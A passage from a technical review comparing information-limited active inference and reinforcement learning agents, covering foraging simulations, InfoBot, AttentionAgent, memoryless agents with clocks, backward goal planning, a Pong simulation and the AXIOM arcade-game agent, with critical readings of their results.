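One set of runs only partly fits this account. In these runs, the agents were slow to revise their initial assumptions about what their readings meant. The attentive agent survived 90.5 per cent of trials, the version with uniform precisions in its planner survived 2.3 per cent, and the uniform agent survived none. This supports the view that the planner is important. But the reversed agent survived 49.2 per cent, even though it had less information about its needs than the uniform agent and put lower weights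 on all of them. At least in these conditions, an uneven allocation helped even when it was reversed.

The learning results are also hard to interpret. According to the main text, the attentive agent learned its hunger signal about 2.4 times as fast as the uniform agent. According to the supplement, it was instead more accurate from the first trial, and both agents levelled off after about five. With the number of observations held equal, accuracy was 0.629 for the attentive agent, 0.299 for the uniform agent and 0.524 for the reversed agent, even though the reversed agent had the lowest hunger precision of the three. Hunger precision alone therefore can't explain the differences in accuracy.

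### Attending to thirst or wanting water

Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues compared the two mechanisms directly in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (October 2026). Some of their agents could sharpen the signal of an urgent need, some could raise their preference for the resource that relieves it, some could do both, and some could do neither. When thirsty, an agent of the first kind gets more reliable information about its thirst, while one of the second kind has the same senses as before but finds water more attractive.

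The researchers also made the task more dangerous. All three needs are now lethal, including oxygen, which falls by two levels per step in water and recovers by one on land, so an agent can drown while it drinks. There is one food tile and one water tile, and an episode lasts 120 steps. Without the inert channel, the budget is 1.95 for three needs. An agent either gives each need 0.65, or gives the most urgent 0.90 and the other two 0.525 each. If the six possible readings are equally likely, concentrating the budget provides 2.85 bits, compared with 2.51 for an even split. The attentive agents still have an information advantage, but it is smaller than before. The planner now also includes information gain about the state of the body.

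Survival is also measured differently, as the average share of an episode that the agent completes, so an agent that dies halfway through scores 0.5.

| Agent | Share of episode survived | 95% interval for the gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mechanism | 0.56 | |
| Precision routing | 0.83 | 0.12 to 0.44 |
| Preference reweighting | 0.67 | −0.06 to 0.27 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.18 to 0.56 |

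Precision routing clearly helped on these 11 layouts, but it is unclear whether preference reweighting alone did. The comparison slightly disadvantages preference reweighting, because oxygen recovers on any dry square and there is no oxygen tile for the agent to prefer. An agent can attend to its oxygen level, but reweighting can protect oxygen only by making the agent leave or avoid the water.

This study also has a better test of the extra-information explanation. In this variant, the simulated body sends equally reliable signals about all three needs, but the agent treats the signal about the urgent need as more reliable. This improved survival by 0.33 on six of the layouts. So the agent can benefit from selective precision without receiving better signals, even though it misjudges how reliable its signals are.

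Precision routing also lowered the agent's average uncertainty about each need by only 0.0014 nats in the second half of the episodes. That average could hide a few moments when certainty mattered a great deal, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain a gain of 0.27 in survival. A further check also suggests that greater certainty was not the cause. When the researchers let preference reweighting use the true bodily levels instead of the agent's beliefs, survival did not change on any of the original layouts.

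Extra information therefore looks less important than the arithmetic alone suggests. This also makes the experiments weaker evidence about limited attention, because the agent already knows its needs almost perfectly. Selective precision more likely helps because it is one way to give the most urgent need extra weight in planning. Grimbly and colleagues propose varying the real noise and the assumed noise separately, which would show how much each contributes.

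### The test on 72 further layouts

Preference reweighting alone had raised survival by 0.36 on the five original layouts where the baseline agent struggled, and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. Grimbly and colleagues' plausible explanation was that reweighting commits the agent too strongly to one need, which could help an agent that is already failing but harm one that is coping. They had noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so they tested it on 72 new layouts with an analysis fixed in advance.

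The prediction failed, since preference reweighting had an effect of −0.008 on the 24 hardest layouts, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.016. The benefit seemed instead to be larger on easier layouts, at 0.059 on the middle layouts and 0.190 on the easiest. The researchers now apply the overcommitment explanation only to the original layouts.

The difficulty of these layouts may partly explain the null result. On 51 of the 72 layouts, the baseline agent survived ten steps during calibration (0.083 of the episode), exactly as long as it would survive if it never relieved its hunger or thirst. The agent plans only three moves ahead, so it may not find a distant water tile, however strong its preference for water.

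Averaged over all 72 layouts, both mechanisms improved survival. Preference reweighting added 0.080, and precision routing added between 0.08 and 0.15. Together, they improved survival by more than the sum of their separate effects. These tests were secondary but planned in advance, and they provide stronger evidence for preference reweighting than the original 11 layouts did.

Since both mechanisms improve survival, we can't tell from watching an animal head for water whether it feels its thirst more clearly or wants water more. Internal measurements can help distinguish the two. On the original layouts, preference reweighting kept the most endangered need further from its lethal limit, by 5 per cent of that need's range, while precision routing had no clear effect on this distance. These measurements don't separate the mechanisms perfectly, because on the new layouts each mechanism also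 changed measurements mainly associated with the other.

### How stronger preferences narrow experience

Preference reweighting also changed what the agent learned about its own body, even though preferences don't appear in the learning rule. The agent learns what its signals mean by counting. When it gets a reading, it adds to the count that links that reading to the bodily level it believes it is at. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* (Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) describes the same kind of rule. It also notes that how much an agent explores depends on how precise its preferences are, and exploration determines which counts can grow.

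Suppose the counts start at 0.1 for each of six possible readings. At a level of thirst the agent has never visited, it gives the correct reading a probability of one sixth. After ten visits, with the correct reading on 65 per cent of them, the probability rises to 0.62. An agent that goes for water as soon as it is slightly thirsty may therefore never learn which reading corresponds to severe thirst.

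Grimbly and colleagues found this pattern in a separate run of 30 longer episodes. With preference reweighting, the share of bodily levels the agent visited fell by 7 to 12 percentage points. The agent's learned model got worse on average across all levels but slightly better on the levels it visited. Precision routing caused no comparable drop in the model's quality.

Intermediate goals similarly narrowed the grid agents' experience, and Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents with more varied experience might cope better if something blocked their usual path. An agent that has always had enough water might also misread its thirst if its water tile dried up, though neither study tested such a case. In both studies, changing the agent's preferences narrowed its experience without tightening its sensory limits.

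### A place the agent would return to by mistake

Limited sensing might also lead an agent to seek something its designers never gave it a preference for. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would return to a place where it still sensed the signals that used to accompany food, even if the food no longer met its need. They compare this to zebrafish that seek out a place where they have received cocaine. The agent has only coarse signals about its body, so it could wrongly infer that it was getting what it needed. Solms and colleagues regard this inference under uncertainty as a possible basis for feeling, though they say that passing such a test would not settle whether the agent feels anything.

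This would be the closest the foraging work comes to showing a limit that creates a goal. The place is not among the agent's preferences, and an agent with perfect access to its bodily state would stop going there. Solms and colleagues also say that their agent has goals of its own, though they describe its preferences as pre-programmed. But the agent would return only because it believed the place satisfied one of those preferences, and they expect it to stop once the unmet need became strong enough to override the misleading signals. Similarly, someone who keeps checking an empty fridge still wants food and has not developed a separate wish to look in the fridge.

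## Reinforcement learners built with narrow information channels

A designer can add an information limit to a reinforcement learner without using active inference. The designer picks a channel inside the agent, measures how much information passes through it, and either caps that amount or subtracts a penalty for it from the reward. The effect depends on where the channel is. Researchers have limited what the agent knows about its goal, what it sees, what it remembers, and how much its beliefs can influence its actions.

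### Consulting the goal as little as possible

An agent with many possible goals has to keep track of which one is current. *What do You Want to do Today?* (van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) introduced the term "relevant goal information" for the amount of information an agent has to keep about its goal to act well.

An agent can need surprisingly little information about its goal to choose each step. In *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, van Dijk (2013) calculated this amount for an agent that walks through connected rooms, where any square can be the goal. Identifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, but the agent can move in only four directions, so no single step can depend on more than two of them. Van Dijk found that always taking a shortest route requires only 1.06 bits per step on average.

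The agent that uses the least information about its goal loses no reward, because it only chooses among the many equally short routes across a room. It chooses routes that serve many goals, so it tends to walk in line with the doorways. Van Dijk calls this ritualised behaviour. The agent uses these routes only because they let it ignore its goal for longer, though an observer might think it likes them.

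The agent also needs different pieces of information about its goal at different times. Suppose two rooms share a doorway, and the agent starts in the first room with four equally likely goals. One is on the square behind the agent. The other three are in the second room, to the left, straight ahead and to the right as the agent enters. Identifying the goal takes two bits. At the start, the agent needs to know only whether to turn round or head for the door, which takes 0.81 bits. It needs nothing more until it enters the second room, where choosing among three directions takes 1.58 bits. It enters that room three times out of four, so the average total is 0.81 + 0.75 × 1.58 = 2 bits.

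Van Dijk and Polani's *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) proposes treating the states where an agent needs new goal information as subgoals, and uses them to divide a task into smaller tasks. In the larger worlds of van Dijk's thesis, the agent needed the most new information around the doorways and where the paths between doorways cross. At a doorway the agent can also forget which door it was heading for, while at a crossing it only has to add detail about its goal.

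These subgoals are not new goals in the sense of the stronger claim about limits. An agent with unlimited memory would go through the same doorway, because it is the only way into the second room. When an agent economises on goal information, the designer learns only where a route divides.

Van Dijk also limited the agent's information about its goal to one of a few symbols, so that the agent knew only which group of squares the goal was in. With six symbols and six equal rooms, the best code gave roughly one symbol to each room. He measured how fully each code used its channel, and in worlds with four, six and nine equal rooms, the measure was highest when the number of symbols matched the number of rooms. The equal rooms make this result less surprising, because a code of this kind uses its channel fully when every symbol is equally common, which happens when the groups are the same size.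 When one of six rooms was much larger than the others, the measure was highest with seven symbols, with the large room split in two.

### InfoBot and decision states

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, brought this idea to neural networks. Their agent receives a goal G at the start of each episode, and learns a policy (here a rule for choosing an action A from the state S and the goal) that maximises

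(average reward) − β × I(A; G | S)

The last term is the mutual information between the action and the goal, given the state. β sets how heavily this information is penalised, so a higher β means a tighter limit, whereas in Ortega and Braun's formula a higher β meant a looser one. As in Gottwald and Braun's 2018 paper, the mutual information equals the average divergence from a default policy, which here is the average of what the agent would do in that state under all its possible goals.

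A network can't easily compute how much information its action carries about the goal, so Goyal and colleagues pass the goal through an encoder that turns it into a noisy summary. The part of the network that picks actions receives the state and the summary, but not the goal itself. The action can't carry more information about the goal than the summary does, so penalising the information in the summary also limits the information in the action. The penalty they use is the summary's divergence from a fixed normal distribution, whose average is an upper bound on the summary's information about the goal.

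A decision state is one where the policy departs from the default. Suppose we remove the goal behind the agent in the two-room grid, so that the three remaining goals are all beyond the door. On every square before the door, the best action is the same for all three goals, so the divergence is zero. On the first square of the second room, the divergence is 1.58 bits, or 1.10 nats. That square is the only decision state on the way to the goal.

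Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct direction there and nothing for a wrong one. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat, it is almost always right. With a penalty of 1, it is right 58 per cent of the time, and higher penalties push its success rate towards one third. Its walk to the door doesn't change, because it uses no goal information. A tight limit of this kind preserves the behaviour that all the goals share and weakens the behaviour that distinguishes them, which is nearly the opposite of single-mindedness.

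Reinforcement learning usually finds subgoals in other ways. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that models often treat states with a high expected total reward as subgoals. In the two-room grid, if the agent preferred earlier rewards, expected reward would rise gradually all the way to the goal, so it would not single out the square where the routes divide. An older approach looks for bottleneck states, which lie on many rewarding paths. Goyal and colleagues object that every square in a T-maze counts as a bottleneck by this definition, but only the junction is a decision state.

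The InfoBot experiments tested whether the penalty helps an agent solve larger mazes than those it trained on. After training on two-room mazes, InfoBot solved mazes of ten small rooms almost every time, while a standard learner with the same goal information solved fewer than half. In another task, the agent had to find an object in one of the rooms around its starting room. It trained with rooms of 3 by 3 squares and then faced larger ones.

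| Agent | Success, 5 × 5 rooms | Success, 8 × 8 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot's network without the penalty | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The network without the penalty did worse than the standard learner, so the improvement comes from the penalty and not from the network's design. The improvement is probably slightly overstated, because Goyal and colleagues tried five values of β and reported the best. They also found that the agent had learned to follow the walls in the chains of rooms and to go straight from doorway to doorway in the object task. Both habits work for any goal in a maze of any size, which explains why they transfer.

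Goyal and colleagues then used the decision states to guide exploration. They trained an encoder on two-room mazes, froze it, and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting states where the encoder used a lot of goal information. The bonus shrank with repeated visits. On five-room mazes, the new agent succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for an agent rewarded for prediction errors and zero for one rewarded for reaching rarely visited states. On three-room mazes, both of those agents did slightly better than the new agent, succeeding 95 per cent of the time compared with 90.

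The new agent goes out of its way to reach junctions, although this is not part of its task. It does so because the designers reward it for reaching them, and its own use of goal information is not limited. The designers used the limit on the earlier agent to find the junctions, then made them goals for the new one.

### A driver that sees ten patches

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) presents AttentionAgent, which plays two video games with a limit on what it sees. In CarRacing, it steers a car around a randomly generated track seen from above. In DoomTakeCover, it dodges fireballs in a three-dimensional room.

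The agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches. It then applies a simple version of the attention operation found in transformers, with patches in place of words. It totals the weights that each patch receives from all the patches and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals. The controller, a small network with 16 memory units, receives only the positions of those ten patches, not their contents. Ten positions in order carry at most about 90 bits, while the shrunken frame takes up about 221,000 bits.

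The whole agent has 3,667 adjustable parameters, compared with about 446,000 for a standard learner and 4.7 million for an agent with a world model, a network trained to compress images and predict what comes next. The usual training methods work poorly with an abrupt choice like picking the top ten patches, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of the agent and favours those with high scores. The resulting agent averaged 914 in CarRacing, where 900 counts as solving the task, and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, where the threshold is 750.

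In CarRacing, AttentionAgent mostly attended to the edges of the road, and it shifted to the bends before it turned. Its designers fixed the number of patches, but it learned from reward alone which ones were useful. The foraging experiments lacked this kind of learning, because Grimbly and colleagues hand-wrote the rule for choosing an urgent need.

Tang and colleagues then changed the scenery without retraining any of the agents.

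| Agent | Original track | New background colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| World model evolved for reward | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| Standard learner (PPO) | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| AttentionAgent | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |

AttentionAgent kept performing well under all three changes. In DoomTakeCover, it also scored between 934 and 1,120 when the walls were made higher, the floor was changed or a box of text was added to the screen. The world model's score fell from 959 to below 250 in each case.

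The narrow channel probably helps, because a new colour can affect the controller only by changing which patches the agent selects. But an agent might also ignore a distraction for other reasons. The standard learner was hardly affected by the red blob. Of the two world-model agents, which had the same design, the one trained entirely for reward coped much better with the bars and the blob than the one trained partly to reproduce images. Learning only from reward can therefore make an agent ignore some distractions without a narrow channel.

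The agent failed when something irrelevant resembled what it had learned to look for. When Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real one, it crossed over and drove on the fake lane. When they replaced the grass with online videos, it stopped at a picture of a cat. They acknowledge that their changes to the scenery suited this kind of agent and did not alter the objects that matter.

A test with random noise in the background shows the effect of the limit more clearly. An agent trained on the ordinary track scored −58 in this test. Agents trained from scratch on the noisy track learned to drive to some extent, but they attended only to the noise and never to the road. Their average score was 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. Tightening the limit made the agents drive worse and did not turn their attention to the road, which is evidence against the idea that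 scarcity produces focus.

The network examines all 529 patches in every frame before it discards 519 of them, so the limit applies to what the controller receives rather than to what the network sees. The network selects the ten patches using only the current frame, and the controller can't request a different view. When a fireball is outside the frame, for example, the agent can't check for it. Parr and Friston's simulated eye, by contrast, chooses where to look next based on what is still uncertain.

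### An agent with a clock and no memory

Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, studied agents with no memory, which choose each action from the latest observation alone. They also penalised the agent for how much its actions depended on its observations. Their agent minimises

(1/β) × (information from observation to action) + (average cost of what happens)

Fox and Tishby call this total a free energy, in the same sense as Ortega and Braun, and β again rises as the penalty on information falls.

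The simplest example has two places and an agent that can't tell which one it is in. The agent can go left or right, and it gets a reward of 1 each time it changes places. If it follows the same rule at every step, its best option is to choose at random, which earns half the possible rewards. If it can see a clock, it can go left on even ticks and right on odd ones, and earn them all.

Fox and Tishby penalise reading the clock as they would any other observation. When β is below 1, the agent ignores the clock and acts at random. Above 1, it starts to alternate. Solving their equations for this case shows that at β = 1.5 the agent keeps to the schedule 93 per cent of the time and earns 87 per cent of the rewards. At β = 2, the figures are 98 and 96 per cent.

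The clock has a stranger effect on a simulated robot that carries items from the left end of a corridor to the right. The robot's location sensor is right 88 per cent of the time, and its load sensor, which detects whether it is carrying something, is right 70 per cent of the time. Each action fails one time in five. When the penalty for using information is high, the robot acts largely at random, and the little information it uses comes from its sensors. As the penalty falls, its behaviour becomes regular enough for the clock to predict its load better than the load sensor does, so it begins to follow a two-step cycle. When the penalty falls further, it settles into a four-step cycle. As the penalty approaches zero, it puts down its cargo on schedule even if its sensors indicate that it is in the wrong place or carrying nothing.

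The robot tries to unload an item it doesn't have when the penalty on attention is almost zero. It does this because it lacks memory, which its schedule only partly replaces. An observer might mistake the behaviour for an obsession with unloading or a sign of very limited attention. An experimenter who varied only the attention penalty would conclude that looser limits make an agent more rigid, which is true of this robot but a poor general rule.

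Fox and Tishby also show that limits on memory and attention are closely related. A designer can treat an agent's memory as a notebook in its environment. At each step, the agent reads its last note and its sensors, writes a new note, and then acts on that note alone. Remembering then means attending to its own notes, so a penalty on attention can limit both memory and sensing. Fox and Tishby leave agents with selective memory to later work.

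### Settling for a good enough action

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) limits the information that passes from an agent's beliefs to its actions. The agent may know a great deal about its environment, but it incurs a penalty of λ for each nat of that knowledge that affects what it does.

The method starts from Thompson sampling, a way of exploring under uncertainty. The agent draws one possible environment at random from its beliefs, then takes the best action for that environment. Its probability of choosing an action therefore equals the probability it assigns to that action being best. In the limited version, the agent draws many possible environments and works out how strongly its action should depend on which of them is real, given the penalty on using information. It then picks one of them at random and acts accordingly.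 This is a form of satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

Arumugam and colleagues illustrate it with three slot machines. The agent estimates their average payouts as −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the penalty for using information is small, the agent explores much as it would with ordinary Thompson sampling. As the penalty grows, it stops playing the machine with the lowest estimated payout, then the middle one, until it plays only the machine with the highest.

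This is the same narrowing as in the consideration sets of Caplin and colleagues. Their conditions give an exact cutoff here, with the agent playing only its favourite once the price reaches 1 per nat. There is a 24 per cent chance that the middle machine actually pays more, but the agent will not discover this unless the favourite pays less than expected. The agent looks sure of its choice because it has stopped acting on its uncertainty, but its beliefs are as uncertain as before.

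When the penalty on information was very high, the simulated agent went back to choosing all three machines equally often, which Arumugam and colleagues present as a third kind of behaviour. By their own formula, this can't be optimal, because always playing the favourite also uses no information and has an expected payout of 1, compared with zero for choosing evenly. The even choices probably come from the algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities and runs for a fixed number of rounds. When the penalty is very high, each round changes the probabilities so little that the algorithm stops long before it reaches the optimum. This limit on computation can be mistaken for a limit on information, which would instead lead the agent to play only the favourite.

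### How these agents compare with the foraging agent

Any of these limits can apply to both reinforcement learners and active inference agents. Since a log preference can serve as a reward, a designer could add InfoBot's penalty to an active inference agent without changing the formula. In both kinds of agent, the designer supplies the goal, and the limit affects how the agent uses information to reach it.

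In either kind of agent, the limit can be a fixed budget or a penalty for using information. AttentionAgent has a fixed budget, like the foraging agent, so it has to select ten patches even on an empty stretch of road. InfoBot has a penalty, so it can use no goal information along a long corridor and then a lot at the junction.

None of these reinforcement learners is scored on reducing uncertainty. InfoBot's exploration bonus comes closest, but it rewards a new agent for reaching a junction whether or not the agent learns anything there. The robot and AttentionAgent have no explicit beliefs about hidden states, so they couldn't calculate an information gain without an added component. The slot machine player does have such beliefs. Because its penalty is for using information and the active inference agent's bonus is for acquiring it, a designer could give one agent both.

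These reinforcement learners also face only one goal at a time. InfoBot gets a new goal in each episode, the car only has to follow the track, and the robot only has to deliver items. Their limits change how they pursue that goal, but the tasks chosen for them never require neglecting one need to serve another, as the foraging agent's task does.

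## Active inference agents on larger tasks: long plans and arcade games

Most of the active inference agents described so far planned only a few moves ahead, so they could score every plan. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With three actions available at each move, there are 27 plans of three moves, but about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ plans of 32 moves. A computer that scored a million plans per second would need almost 60 years to choose one move. Sophisticated inference makes the problem worse, because it also branches on what the agent might observe.

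An agent that plans far ahead therefore has to ignore nearly all of its possible plans. This limit on search could make the agent seem single-minded even if it senses everything, depending on which plans it ignores.

An early remedy was to sample the plans. In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020), Fountas and colleagues replaced hand-written probability tables with deep neural networks so an agent could work from images. Their agent explores selected branches of the tree of plans and trains a "habitual" network to imitate the results of the search. It also adjusts the precision of its predictions, which they describe as a form of attention. This precision weighting also has no fixed total, so it doesn't force the agent to neglect anything.

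### Working backwards from a goal

Another remedy is to start from the goal. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) give an agent an intended state, a hidden state that it assumes it will reach, in addition to its usual preferences over observations. The agent then works out which states it must avoid on the way.

Suppose a rat is on square 3 of a six-square corridor and intends to reach square 6. At each step it can move one square or stay put. Squares 5 and 6 are within one step of the goal, square 4 is within two, and square 3 is within three. The rat's next move therefore has to take it to a square within two steps of the goal. Only square 4 meets this condition, so the agent adds a large penalty to any plan whose next step leaves the rat on square 2 or 3.

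The probability of a plan is now proportional to e^(−G−H), where G is the expected free energy and H is the expected penalty. The agent calculates H from a table of which moves are possible, so each step backwards is a series of yes-or-no checks. One of the paper's mazes has 100 squares, and the agent is 12 steps from its goal with five options at each step. There are about 244 million plans of that length, but working backwards takes at most 6,000 checks. The method also handles barriers like the ones that trapped the short-sighted rats in the second section, because it counts permitted moves instead of distance.

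Friston and colleagues tested it on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player rearranges four balls on three towers to match a target, with 360 possible arrangements. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems and were allowed up to 12 moves per problem. Both evaluated only their next move. The ordinary agent preferred observations that matched the target. It solved problems that needed up to four moves, because a partly correct arrangement looks more like the target than a wrong one does. The agent with an intended state solved every problem, including those that needed eight moves or more.

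Both agents had the same short horizon, but the second was more focused because it had an intended state, supplied by its designers, and a rule for excluding moves that make no progress. The short horizon alone left the first agent stuck.

A reinforcement learner that knows the puzzle's rules could do the same thing with dynamic programming, the family of methods from which Friston and colleagues adapted theirs. If each move earns a reward of −1, the value of an arrangement is minus the number of moves to the target, and the learner only has to move to a neighbouring arrangement with a higher value.

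Excluding slow routes also excludes detours the agent could learn from, which would be a handicap in the hand-worked T-maze. The correct arm is one step from the junction whichever side it is on, so the rule penalises every state except being in that arm. Entering an arm at random has an even chance of avoiding the penalty, but visiting the cue always incurs it. If the penalty is large, the rat will guess. The paper acknowledges that the method suits agents that have a precise goal and know how their moves change the world.

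One solution is to explore first and choose a goal afterwards. In another of the paper's simulations, the agent sees only whether its current square in a maze is white or black, and it finds black squares unpleasant. For the first 256 steps it has no intended state, and curiosity drives it to visit every square before returning to any. The designers then give it a destination. When it prefers white squares to black by about 2.7 to 1, it takes a short cut across a black square. At about 55 to 1, it follows a route of about 20 steps that avoids every black square. Its preferences still influence the route because a strong enough dislike removes black squares from the table of possible moves.

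### Pong without a reward for hitting the ball

In the DishBrain experiment, which Leventov cited in his reply to Byrnes, the neurons received unpredictable stimulation when they missed the ball. Friston and colleagues simulated this with an agent that sees a grid of 30 pixels, each on or off. It can move a paddle left or right, but at the start it doesn't know that it controls anything or what its hidden states look like. When it misses the ball, all 30 pixels become random.

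The agent gradually learns that some states produce unpredictable observations and so have high ambiguity, one of the two terms in expected free energy. If each of the 30 pixels is equally likely to be on or off, the ambiguity is 30 × 0.693, or about 21 nats, compared with almost none when the ball is in play. The agent avoids these states by trying to hit the ball. After about two minutes of simulated time, it was managing rallies of up to seven hits.

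The agent received no reward for hits, but its goal still came from its designers' choices. They used a score that counts against unpredictable observations, and they made misses unpredictable. If they had made hits unpredictable instead, the same agent should have learned to miss. The agent would also have the same aim with unlimited attention, so the simulation doesn't support the claim that limits create goals.

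Friston and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning cannot explain this behaviour, because nobody knows what a dish of neurons finds rewarding. This is a fair point about the neurons but less convincing for the simulated agent, because a designer could easily give a reinforcement learner a penalty for unpredictable observations. The paper compares its active inference agents only with each other.

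On a wider and shallower court, the agent took about twice as long to learn and never hit the ball more than four times in a row. By the time a miss was imminent, it was often too late to reach the ball. Avoiding noise wasn't enough for this harder game, so the designers specified the goal by making the states in which the agent hits the ball its intended states. The new agent played fluently after about three minutes.

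### How AXIOM turns pixels into objects

The designers specified the number of hidden states in all of these simulations. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that builds much more of its own model while it plays simple arcade games. The paper's contact authors work at VERSES, a company that sells active inference technology. Friston and several of his co-authors on the backward-planning paper are also affiliated with VERSES.

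AXIOM consists of four mixture models. A mixture model represents each data point as coming from one of several clusters, and can grow by adding clusters.

The agent first divides the image into objects. It assigns each of the screen's 33,600 pixels to one of at most 32 coloured blobs, based on the pixel's position and colour. It then describes each blob with ten numbers, which cover its position, speed, colour and size, and how long it has been out of sight. This reduces an image of about 100,000 numbers to at most 320.

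A second model sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The agent then applies what it learns about one falling bomb to every other bomb.

A third model contains a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding to the left. Each motion is a linear rule for calculating an object's next position from its current one, and all objects share the library.

The last model predicts which of these motions an object will follow next, and whether a reward will come with it. It bases the prediction on the object's type, position and speed, the player's action, and the nearest other object within a certain radius. For example, if a ball is falling and a paddle is just below it, this model can predict a switch from "falling" to "rising", while the motion library supplies the new path.

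AXIOM also uses precision to decide which objects to learn from. If an object is absent or stationary, the agent reduces the precision of that object's data to zero, so the object doesn't affect what the agent learns about types and motions. This is attention in the sense of precision weighting, but again there is no fixed total, so ten moving objects would all get full precision.

The agent adds a new cluster when none of its existing clusters explains an observation well enough. Early in a game, it may store each collision as a separate event. Every 500 frames, it looks for pairs of similar clusters in the last model and merges a pair if the merged version predicts rewards and motions at least as well. For example, after the ball has hit the bottom of the screen in a few different places, merging lets the agent infer that hitting the bottom edge anywhere is bad.

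To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 plans of 32 moves, three times each. About half of the plans are random. Most of the rest come from a running record of which actions appeared in good plans, and the agent always includes its previous best plan. After scoring the plans, it uses the best tenth to update the record and takes the first action of the best plan.

The score is the predicted reward plus 0.1 times the expected information gain, with a small discount for later moves. Kouw's derivation gives expected free energy only when the weight on information gain is 1, so the designers have in effect tuned an exploration bonus. The rewards come from the game, as they would for a reinforcement learner.

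### Ten games in 10,000 steps

The AXIOM team built ten test games with help from a language model. The games resemble classics such as Pong and Breakout, but all the objects are plain coloured shapes. The player usually gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure. Each agent had only 10,000 steps to learn a game.

The team compared AXIOM with two strong reinforcement learners, BBF and DreamerV3. BBF has no model of the game, while DreamerV3 learns a world model with neural networks. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs, along with results for two reduced versions of AXIOM.

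| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
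| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

The full version of AXIOM beat both rivals in six games and tied with the better one in two. The paper claims that it did at least as well as both in every game, but its averages in Cross and Drive were lower than either rival's. It led by a very wide margin in Gold and Hunt. When the team gave the rivals 100,000 steps, BBF eventually matched AXIOM's earlier performance in Hunt, while DreamerV3 still played almost at random. In Gold, both rivals improved but levelled off below AXIOM.

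These results are impressive for so little learning time, but the games suit AXIOM's assumptions well because their objects are distinct, move in simple ways and rarely interact. BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn that objects exist. They also received smaller images than AXIOM did, in line with their published settings. A reinforcement learner that started with a similar model of objects would have been a fairer comparison. The team has published the agent's code and the games, so other researchers can run that test.

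### Removing curiosity and merging

AXIOM without information gain is close to such an opponent. It keeps the same model of objects and the same planner but scores plans by predicted reward alone, so it is in effect a model-based reinforcement learner. It scored higher than the full version in eight of the ten games and beat both rivals in nine.

In most games the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, but it was large in Cross and Drive. At the start, collisions are informative because the agent hasn't seen many, so a curious agent seeks them out and loses points. The team expects curiosity to matter more in games where rewards are harder to find. At least in these games, the information term doesn't explain why AXIOM beat the reinforcement learners, and AXIOM's model of objects is a much more likely explanation.

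The score alone can mislead, as it does in Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road. The agent without curiosity stopped trying after a few collisions and settled into something like the dark room, a safe place with nothing to gain. It still scored −7, the best result in that row of the table.

Merging mattered most in Gold and Hunt, where the player can move freely in two dimensions. Without it, the agent's scores fell by about three quarters, probably because it had to learn about each part of the screen separately. In Cross, merging hurt the agent's performance. After the agent merged its experiences of moving up the road into one familiar cluster, moving up no longer seemed informative, but hitting different cars did.

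### Whether a limit on representation makes AXIOM focus

Merging clusters limits what the agent represents by discarding differences that don't help it predict rewards or motions, much as *Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration* recommends. But the agent merges clusters whether or not it is running out of room, so the test without merging shows the benefit of generalising but not how the agent would behave under a shortage.

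AXIOM has hard caps of 32 objects, 32 types, 500 motions, and 5,000 clusters in the last model. The published tests never vary these caps, and at least some are far too high to have any effect. In Explode, for example, the agent needs only three types, for the player, the bomber and the bombs.

An experimenter could lower AXIOM's cap on objects, keep the rewards the same and check which objects the agent still tracked. It may well not keep the important ones, because when it adds an object, it starts from the pixel that its existing objects explain worst, whether or not that pixel is relevant to reward. With room for only a few objects, it might track a bright piece of scenery and lose the ball. The driver with a few bits of attention did better by allocating them according to what was at stake.

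Two of the team's other tests restrict the information the agent can use, though neither isolates the effect of a limit. In one, the last model learns whether another object is within a fixed distance but not exactly where it is. This version scored higher than the standard one in nine games. However, the designers had adjusted the distance by hand, which gave the agent more help with the game as a whole even though it received less information about each moment.

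In the other test, the team changed the colours of all the objects halfway through. AXIOM often treated them as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its performance dropped for a while. When the designers set it to ignore colour and identify objects by shape, the drop disappeared in games such as Explode. This setting made no difference in Hunt or Fruits, where good and bad objects have the same shape. Ignoring colour helps only if colour is irrelevant, and here the designers made that decision for the agent. Tang and colleagues' AttentionAgent, by contrast, had to learn from reward which parts of the image to use.

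### Running with less time and power

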